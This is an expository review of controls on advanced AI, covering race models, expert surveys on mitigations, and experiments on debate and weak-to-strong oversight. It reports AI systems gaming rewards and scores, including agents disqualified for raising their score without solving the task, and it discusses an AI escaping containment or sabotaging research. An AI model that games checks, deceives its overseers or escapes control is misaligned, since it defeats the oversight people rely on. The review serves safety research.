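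The armed forces could manage most of the performance risks with their existing design procedures. Salmon and colleagues say the other risks require new controls on the developers, inside the AGI and in the wider system around it. They say conventional safety management has never dealt with the goal-alignment and superintelligence risks. In an earlier paper on the same aircraft, *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2022) had identified those risks as the most critical.

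Peter Bradley reached a similar conclusion about ISO 31000 in a 2020 article, *Risk management standards and the active management of malicious intent in artificial superintelligence*. Under the standard, an organisation identifies its risks, analyses them, and chooses and monitors controls. Bradley objects that a superintelligence could work against the controls or attack in a way the organisation had not identified, much as a professional criminal would. He proposes borrowing methods used to manage criminal threats, which are designed to detect and block hostile intent. He particularly wants operators to look for signs of treachery while the AI is still weak enough for them to intervene.

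Bradley's proposal is an untested argument, but the objection also applies to fault trees. Suppose a container has ten possible exits, each of which holds nine times out of ten. An accidental fault that strikes one exit at random gets through 10% of the time. If the exits fail independently, an intelligent system that can try all of them gets out about 65% of the time. Reliability figures from ordinary equipment would badly understate the risk from such a system.

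### Races and the incentive to use controls

A control has no effect if developers decide not to pay for it. Researchers study this decision with race models, which treat developers as players in a game.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random from between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is high, capability affects who wins much more than cutting corners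 does.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The team also bears an extra risk of disaster of *ε* if it wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop lowering their precautions when the two are equal, at

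*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at total safety if that figure exceeds 1. With five teams, full enmity and *μ* = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
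|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more rivals and greater enmity both make disaster more likely, as most people would expect. More surprisingly, information about the teams' capabilities can also make it more likely. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to have any chance of winning, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

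However, if skill matters enough and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams makes a weak, reckless one less likely to win. With *μ* = 4 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is about 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five. When skill matters little and enmity is low, making all capabilities public can also be safer than letting each team know only its own.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. Their result on information could be read as an argument for secrecy, but they note that secrecy can make trust harder to build. The model leaves out what outsiders could do with the information, such as checking whether a developer's precautions are adequate. It uses no data, and it assumes that precautions slow a team down and that only the winner can cause a disaster.

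Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri model the race as an "all-pay contest" in *The race for an artificial general intelligence* (2020), meaning that every team pays for its research but only the winner gets the prize. A team that expects to lose does better to stay out, so Naudé and Dimitri conclude that the number of competitors is unlikely ever to be very large. This is mildly reassuring if more competitors make the race more dangerous.

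Naudé and Dimitri consider three ways for governments to change the race to build AGI. The first is a second prize for a useful system short of AGI, which makes the race less of an all-or-nothing gamble. It also makes it more likely that somebody builds the dominant AGI, so public control becomes more urgent. They are more positive about taxing AI, which reduces what the winner gains, and about public procurement, in which a government uses its purchases to reward cooperation. They derived these conclusions from the logic of the contest and had no records of teams entering or leaving an AGI race under different taxes.

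In the models described so far, teams calculate their best choice. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses evolutionary game theory, in which developers tend to copy whatever has worked for others. The paper examines when leaving developers alone produces a bad result for the group.

In a simplified version for a short race, unsafe teams go 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, but with probability *p* a disaster wipes out their gains. A full prize won at normal speed counts as 1. On average, two safe teams get 0.5 each, while two unsafe teams get 0.75(1 − *p*) each because they finish sooner. When an unsafe team races a safe one, the unsafe team gets 1.5(1 − *p*) on average and the safe team gets nothing.

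The group does better if everyone is safe when 0.5 exceeds 0.75(1 − *p*), which means *p* is above one-third. But safety spreads by imitation only if safe teams also do better than unsafe ones against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. Against that mix, a safe team averages 0.25 and an unsafe one 1.125(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers drift towards unsafe behaviour even though all of them would be better off safe, and a regulator could help. Above 78%, they have enough reason to be careful without one. With five teams in each race, the same assumptions raise the upper end of this range to about 94%.

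If the risk of catastrophe is below one-third, developers in the model are better off when they are allowed to take risks than when they must follow a safety rule. This result counts only the developers' payoffs. Few people outside the race would accept a 30% chance of catastrophe so that AI arrived 1.5 times as fast. Including the harm to outsiders would lower the level of risk at which regulation is worthwhile, perhaps to a tiny fraction of one-third.

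Han and colleagues found that the outcome of a long race depends less on the chance of disaster, and more on the chance that monitoring catches an unsafe team, than the outcome of a short race does. In some conditions, the group would benefit from more risk-taking in a long race. A regulator would therefore need to know how long the race will last, which developers themselves don't know. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds that real developers are unequal in size and influence. In its simulations, that inequality lessens the conflict between what suits each team and what suits the group, because a few well-connected developers can lead the others towards safe behaviour, though they could presumably lead them towards unsafe behaviour too.

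## What experts judge to be effective

Risk models of AGI depend on probabilities that nobody can measure, so the people who build them guess or ask specialists. Several research teams have asked specialists about risk controls directly. The specialists widely agree on what developers should do, but their answers provide little information about how much any single measure would reduce the risk.

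### What developers should do

In the spring of 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society to take a survey, and 51 responded (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). Respondents rated up to 50 statements of the form "AGI labs should ..." from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). In the survey, "AGI labs" meant companies that say they want to build AGI, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Microsoft and Meta.

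On average, respondents agreed with all 50 statements, and the overall mean score was 1.39. The average statement had 85% of respondents in favour and under 5% against. Seven statements each had the support of all but one respondent (98%). These covered risk assessment before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits, restrictions on how a model may be used, red teaming (in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave), monitoring after release, and checking research for possible harms before publishing it. The only statement without majority support was that labs should notify one another before deploying a powerful model.

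Some of the statements come close to the older proposals for controlling AGI:

| Labs should ... | Mean score |
|---|---|
| assess risks before deploying powerful models | 1.9 |
| use state-of-the-art safety and alignment techniques | 1.7 |
| pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.6 |
| practise an emergency plan, which might include switching systems off | 1.6 |
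| contain models with sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.3 |
| increase the compute for their largest training runs only gradually | 1.2 |
| register large training runs with a government body | 1.1 |
| not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones | 0.6 |

Schuett and colleagues did not ask respondents for their reasons, so the scores combine views about effect, cost and practicality. Someone might think containment very effective but too expensive, or think audits nearly useless but cheap enough to be worth having. The scores therefore don't show that respondents expect containment to work less well than a pause. A high score also doesn't mean that developers follow the practice.

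The survey's wording also made it hard to disagree. Someone who thinks a pause would be pointless for any foreseeable model can still agree that labs should pause when capabilities are "sufficiently" dangerous. Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract phrasing raised the level of agreement, and they call this "a feature, not a bug" because standard-setters can work out the details later. That is a fair defence of the survey as a starting point for standards, but whether a containment measure works depends on those details.

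### Whether measures would work if done well

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) approached 303 specialists for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, and 76 completed the questionnaire. The respondents rated how far they agreed that each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four risks if developers of large general-purpose models adopted it. The risks, based on the EU's AI Act, were disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and threats to public health and safety such as chemical or biological weapons.

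Uuk and colleagues recommend eight of the measures. The table gives the lowest and highest shares of respondents who agreed that each would work, across the four risks.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70% | 91% |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 70% | 86% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66% | 75% |
| Outside assessment of a company's testing procedure | 63% | 83% |
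| Third-party audits of models before deployment | 62% | 87% |
| Risk-focused governance, such as a board risk committee | 59% | 79% |
| Risk thresholds set by a third party that trigger a halt | 51% | 78% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51% | 84% |

Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required every measure, that companies carried it out properly and that a capable regulator supervised them. The percentages therefore describe the measures at their best. Suppose an audit halves a risk when auditors do it well and achieves nothing otherwise. If they do it well one time in five, auditing reduces the risk by only 10%. Several respondents protested that the measures' effect depended on such "ifs". The written comments are often more informative than the percentages. In them, respondents point out that auditors lack standard methods and that a company assessing its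 own model has a motive to find it safe.

The share of people who think a measure works is also different from how well they think it works. Suppose all respondents expect measure A to reduce a risk by 2%, while half expect measure B to reduce it by 80% and half expect it to do nothing. A gets 100% agreement and B gets 50%, but the average expected reduction is 2% for A and 40% for B. A policymaker who chose by level of agreement would pick A, even though B's average expected effect is 20 times larger.

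Respondents who favoured incident reporting often compared it with aviation, where reporting systems have a good record. The airline industry can learn from a crash, but lessons about a catastrophe that nobody survives have to come entirely from near misses, which several respondents wanted reports to include. Reports, like tests, also reduce risk only if somebody acts on them.

The survey's findings on feasibility are less positive than its headline figure suggests. Uuk and colleagues report that at least 91% of respondents considered each measure technically feasible, but this figure includes everyone who didn't answer "not feasible". Only 24 people commented on feasibility, and some doubted that anyone can forecast a model's risks before training it or reliably remove a dangerous ability from a trained model.

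None of the four risks was that people would lose control of an AI system. The models in question were the largest of mid-2024, probably including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Applying the ratings to AGI therefore assumes that a measure suited to those models and harms would also work on a system that might resist it.

### Risk with and without "pragmatic mitigations"

The largest recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked experts for probabilities, which neither survey did. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to famous colleagues. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

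For each of 24 risks, experts with relevant knowledge divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue what they are doing but add no further measures specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks.

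Under business as usual, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. With pragmatic mitigations, only five remained above 10%, but all 24 were still above 5%. These are some of the largest risks:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
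| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | about 17% | 9% | about 47% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The fourth row is closest to the traditional worry about AGI. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-proliferation, whether the harm comes from misuse, bad goals or accident. The experts expected reasonable efforts to remove a little under half of the risk in each of these two categories.

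The study's definition of "catastrophic" included more than a million deaths, financial losses of at least $100 billion, or a global loss of privacy. The 12% figure for dangerous capabilities therefore covers more than the chance of a million deaths. Adding up the 24 figures would not give the overall chance of a catastrophe, because a single event could count under several risks.

The study can't show which measures would bring about the improvement. The experts were told little more than the quoted phrase about pragmatic and cost-effective efforts, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that different people may have imagined different policies. The written comments confirm this. One expert, writing about dangerous capabilities, listed limits on compute, compulsory tests before release and incident reporting, among other things. Another, writing about AI with its own goals, expected much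 of the reduction to come from rules forcing labs to adopt basic internal security and from slower AI progress, which some people would not consider pragmatic.

Even if everyone had imagined the same package, a single total would not show how much each part contributed. If audits, better training and stricter security together lowered a risk from 17% to 9%, the audits might account for all eight points or for none. The researchers would have had to ask about the package with and without audits to isolate their effect. They say they did not ask which measures would work, and they suggest a further Delphi study on that question.

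The comparison between risks is also ambiguous. Experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe fell by more percentage points for some of the largest risks, perhaps because they consider those risks easier to reduce, or because a high estimate has further to fall. The drop in expected severity was statistically significant for all 24 risks, which shows that respondents consistently expected mitigation to help. This is unsurprising, because the second scenario is the first with extra precautions.

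### Who answered

The samples differ in ways that could affect the results. About half of the respondents to Schuett and colleagues worked at AGI labs, and they gave the highest mean score, 1.54 against 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia. This may be because people close to the technology take its risks more seriously, or because the researchers drew many of the statements from what labs already did or planned to do. Lab staff were less supportive than the others of pausing development when dangerous capabilities appear (1.4 against 1.9). With so few respondents that difference could be chance, though it is what one would expect from people whose own projects would stop.

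In the 2024 survey, people from industry made up 17% of those invited but only 8% of respondents, or about six people. Uuk and colleagues suspect the survey missed practical objections as a result. Third-party audits were rated highly both in this sample and in the one with many lab employees, so their popularity is probably not due to the interests of one sector.

The two surveys are not independent, however. Noemi Dreksler worked on both, and the second took many of its measures from the first. The Delphi study draws on the same community. Its co-authors, many of whom sat on the panel, include Holtman, McLean, Salmon and Han, who have all published on AGI or its control. Such people know the subject well, but they may be inclined to think that the problems they study are serious and the remedies useful.

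Two features of the Delphi study could strengthen this effect. Some panellists had nominated themselves, and each person rated only risks within their own expertise, so the number of ratings per risk ranged from 34 to 163. Someone who chooses to specialise in a danger probably considers it greater than most people do. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. (Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments.)

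If the panel overestimated every figure by the same factor, the proportional effect of mitigation would not change. Halving both figures for AI with its own goals gives a fall from 8.5% to 4.5%, still a reduction of about 47%. But the absolute benefit would halve, and governments need that figure to compare benefit with cost. If the panel was too optimistic about policy, the proportion would be wrong too.

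### Forecasts about particular safeguards

Forecasts can be more useful when the question specifies the control, the harm and the date. The Forecasting Research Institute used such questions in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the probability of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

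The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if two sets of controls were also in force. Developers would have to keep the weights of their most advanced models private and protect the models against attempts to bypass their safety training, and companies selling synthetic genetic material would have to screen customers and orders. On these medians, AI adds 0.95 percentage points of risk and the controls remove 0.85 of them, or 89%.

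This is much closer to an estimate of effect than a level of agreement is, but the 0.4% figure covers several controls together and concerns people misusing AI. Controls on an AGI that acts on its own might do much better or much worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel when a major government would restrict the release of a model. The answers would help predict whether governments will use a control, but not how well it would work.

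The biology forecasts are unusual because researchers could check some related forecasts. Most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

A second check found an error in the opposite direction. Active Site, a nonprofit organisation, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent up to eight weeks on basic laboratory tasks, some with only the internet and others with language models as well. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared the results with predictions 77 people had made beforehand. The table shows the percentage of novices who completed all three main tasks.

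| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The two groups of novices did not differ by a statistically significant amount, so the trial found no measurable benefit from the models available in summer 2025. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the worst predictions, but there were only 17 of them and the differences between groups of forecasters could be due to chance. The two checks suggest that experts underestimated how well AI would do on a test and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the lab. Someone judging a control on AGI has to estimate both how capable the system will be and what difference that makes in practice.

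The trial did not test any safeguards. Active Site used some models with their biological safeguards removed, so it could measure what the models themselves could contribute. The forecast that controls would remove most of the added risk remains untested.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial's result and one another's predictions. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their answers moved closer together. They had at least one measured result to guide them, whereas the Delphi panel saw summaries of its own members' opinions. A group can converge on a wrong answer this way.

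## Experiments on supervising more capable systems

Experts can only estimate how well most controls on AGI would work, but researchers have measured how well one group, called scalable oversight, works on existing AI systems. These methods let people, or weaker AI systems, judge work they could not check unaided.

Developers need ways to supervise more capable systems because of how they train models. People score a model's answers, often through a second model that predicts their scores, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. If people can't tell a good answer from a bad one that looks good, training rewards both. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Nobody could say with confidence whether the code did what the user wanted or was safe to run.

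Researchers have no superhuman system to supervise, so they test how well a weaker supervisor can judge or teach a stronger model. The supervisor may be a person without the relevant knowledge, a small AI model, or a model that has not seen the document a question is about. The researchers choose questions to which they already know the answers, so they can measure how often the supervisor, or the model it taught, is right.

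Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried about the simplest method possible, letting people chat with an unreliable language model while they worked on difficult questions. The participants did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did unaided, presumably because they noticed some of its mistakes. A supervisor of AGI might not notice the system's mistakes, so other methods use a second AI system to point them out.

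### Debate and its theory

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Both see the question, state an answer, and then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards each system for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which would make honesty the winning strategy.

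Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters have narrowed the choice to one point that is easy to check, so the judge doesn't need to know everything about both places.

Irving and colleagues support the idea with an argument from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. A judge working alone can settle only questions it can answer directly. If a stronger system supplies a solution, the judge can also settle questions whose solutions it can check. If a second system points out flaws in the solution, the judge can settle still harder questions, and each further round of criticism extends this to harder questions again. Irving and colleagues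 prove that with enough rounds and perfect play, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 168 primes up to 1,000, but suppose Alice claims 169. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and because her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, and Alice has to divide it again. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, perhaps 901, which Alice calls prime although it is 17 × 53. The judge has checked a few sums and one number instead of a thousand. A range of a billion numbers would take only about 30 rounds.

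Irving and colleagues call these arguments analogies because real systems do not play perfectly and human judges are not algorithms. The original theory also allowed the honest debater an unrealistic amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions of debate in which an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against a dishonest debater with exponentially more.

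In the 2018 experiment, a simple program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. When two debaters competed to show it the pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters chose which pixels to reveal but could not lie about their values.

### Whether debate helps the judge

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could see only the two possible answers, three rounds of argument and quotations that a program had checked against the text. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The table shows how often judges chose correctly.

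| | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Reading the story | 93% | 89% or more |

Model judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as a single adviser did. This is what one would expect if lying is harder than refuting a lie. However, the debaters' main advantage over the judges was that they had read the story. Verified quotations can make up for a judge not having read the story, but not for a judge being unable to follow the reasoning.

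Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, included tasks in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw, such as mathematics and logic. Across all nine tasks, debate was better than a single adviser. They acknowledge that this comparison is weak because the adviser was assigned the wrong answer half the time, and that a judge answering alone is a better baseline. When the judge saw everything, GPT-3.5 as judge gained a little from debate on the text-only tasks. Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference, and the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better alone.

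Kenton and colleagues found a more favourable result when the stronger model defended its own answer. If that answer was wrong, judges were much more likely to detect the error when an opponent argued against it, although having an opponent also made them somewhat less accurate when the stronger model was right.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. The stronger model in each pair proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three pairs, adding the critic lowered the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic did not help the judge.

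In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Neither was true of the other two pairs. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. If it is right, an AGI critic could easily be better than its human judge at recognising wrong solutions, but the judge would find it harder to check its claims.

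They also found that a single critique gave most of the benefit and that rebuttals added no measurable benefit. The 2024 experiments likewise showed no significant gain from extra rounds. This is a bad sign for the theory, in which the judge needs many rounds to settle the hardest problems.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a cooperative alternative to debate, in which two advisers work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with this format than with debate, but stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. Cooperation may be easier to follow, but a judge gets no warning if both advisers make the same mistake.

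All but one of the experiments since 2022 described so far relied mainly or entirely on AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 people. The researchers chose ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The models in the table did the same but were not assigned a belief.

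| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

People who questioned a single adviser did not improve, so debate seems to help people in a realistic setting, where no text is hidden and the judge knows less. But a supervisor who is right 57.6% of the time is still a poor one, since guessing would be right 50% of the time. Combining the votes of small groups, with more weight for confident members, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

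The paper's title slightly overstates the weakness of AI judges. Most of the models in the table could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had less room to improve than the people did. When Carro and colleagues instructed models to start with true or false beliefs, as the people had, debate raised GPT-4o's score from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1%. Three other commercial models showed no significant change.

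### Training with debate

Most of these experiments used models that had not been trained to debate, although Irving and colleagues had proposed debate as a training method. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions and supplied the reward. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

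When the model trained without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while the model's accuracy fell. Researchers call this reward hacking: the model learns to get high scores without doing the task well. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and then held steady. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers.

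The steadiness matters more than the two extra points because a developer without correct answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and so doesn't know when to stop training. The debate results also gave some support to the theory about rounds. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, letting the first model reply to the critic made the judge more reliable.

However, the critic needed a word limit, because in early trials without one it quickly came to win almost every debate. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors fully. That length may be enough to explain a slip in a mathematics problem, but perhaps not a fault involving many parts of a large program. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players in a similar way.

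### Weak-to-strong training

Debate tries to improve the supervisor's judgement. Weak-to-strong training accepts the supervisor's mistakes and relies on the stronger model to learn more than it was taught. Burns and colleagues introduced a three-step test of this idea at OpenAI, which later studies such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also use:

1. Train a small model, the teacher, on correct answers.
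2. Train a large model, the student, on the teacher's answers, including the wrong ones.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the best result that it could have achieved. This is the ceiling.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6 of the gap. A score of 0 means the student is only as good as its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's mistakes didn't lower the student's accuracy. The student here is still wrong 28% of the time. Nobody could calculate the score for work that people can't check, because finding the ceiling requires correct answers.

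A student model can outperform its teacher because it learned a good deal in earlier training, and the teacher's answers mainly show it which task to do. The student tends not to copy the teacher's mistakes if they follow no easily learned pattern.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. With the weakest teacher, the strongest student recovered about 25%, which rose to nearly 80% when training also reinforced the student's own confident answers. In chess, students recovered more than 40% when the teacher was not much smaller, but almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers.

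Students did worst on the task closest to real supervision, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, where they usually recovered only about 0.1 of the performance gap. Developers use such predictions as the reward when they train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

Later studies confirm that the size of the gap matters. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), students improved more when their teachers were closer to them in size. Students can also do worse than their teachers on unfamiliar material. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), this happened with 11 of the 19 kinds of corrupted image tested. An AGI would often meet situations that its training did not cover, so this failure may be more informative than a high score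 on familiar questions.

In 2026, AI agents did this kind of research themselves. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two people spent seven days improving existing weak-to-strong methods for a pair of small models and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing the results. They recovered 0.97 of the gap, at a cost of about $18,000. Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automating such research is already practical.

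The agents' best method, which they had found on chat tasks, also recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. Anthropic then tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train its commercial models, and found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic suspects that the agents exploited peculiarities of the models and data they had been given.

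A server used the correct answers to calculate how much of the gap each idea recovered, then sent that score to the agents. The agents therefore relied on correct answers while searching for methods that work without them. Some also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, and the researchers disqualified those results. For work that nobody can check, there would be no such score to guide the search, and cheating would be harder to notice.

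### Larger gaps and chains of overseers

If supervision works best across small gaps in capability, developers could divide a large gap into steps. A trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger one, which would oversee the next, as in Armstrong's chain of AI systems with people at the bottom. Burns and colleagues tried this by training models of intermediate size. It helped the largest students considerably in chess, but only slightly on language tasks and not at all in predicting people's preferences.

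In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how reliable such chains would be. They had language models play four games between an overseer and an opponent, and rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games in eleven. They measured the models' general ability by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which answers users prefer.

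The table gives their estimates for an overseen system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate, with the overseer as judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players look for a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Preventing an AI's escape in a narrated simulation | 9.4% |

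All four estimated success rates are poor, and they fall further as the capability gap between the supervisor and the system grows. The rate for Debate is by far the highest, but a judge who tossed a coin would succeed 50% of the time.

A chain succeeds only if every step does. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, a five-step chain succeeds 59% of the time and a ten-step chain 35%. Shorter steps are more reliable, but the chain then needs more of them.

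Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability. Against a system 800 points more capable, the overseer would win 9% of the time. If the gap were split into four steps of 200 points, each step would succeed 76% of the time and all four together 33% of the time, the highest success rate of any chain in this example.

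Without the initial advantage, a chain is less likely to succeed than direct oversight. Overseeing a system 400 points stronger in one step would succeed 9% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each step would succeed 24% of the time, and both would succeed only 6% of the time. Finding tasks that favour the overseer, such as checking a proof, is therefore most important.

Even a reliable chain may fail if developers use it often enough. If each use has a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure reaches 50% after about 69 uses.

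These calculations are more useful for comparing strategies than for predicting what will happen with AGI. Engels and colleagues note that, in practice, success at one step may depend on success at another. The models were also role-playing, and a model that describes an escape in a story may be unable to carry one out.

### Whether the results apply to AGI

The best argument for these methods is that the supervisor doesn't have to be as capable as the system. In debate, the stronger system helps to find the faults, so its help may improve as it becomes more capable. Khan and colleagues observed this with more persuasive debaters, and debate training has kept a weak judge useful for longer. If each generation of models judges the next, developers may also never have to oversee a system far more capable than its overseer. Kenton and colleagues consider this a realistic way for AGI to develop.

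To justify trusting an AI system, however, developers would need more than good results in experiments. Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The argument that the agent is safe needs four claims:

- The agent has become good at debate.
- Being good at debate means that it is mostly honest.
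- It will not become much less honest once in use.
- Its work can tolerate some errors.

Most of the experiments test how well debate exposes wrong answers, which is relevant to the second claim. They provide little evidence for the last two claims, which depend on how and where the company uses the agent.

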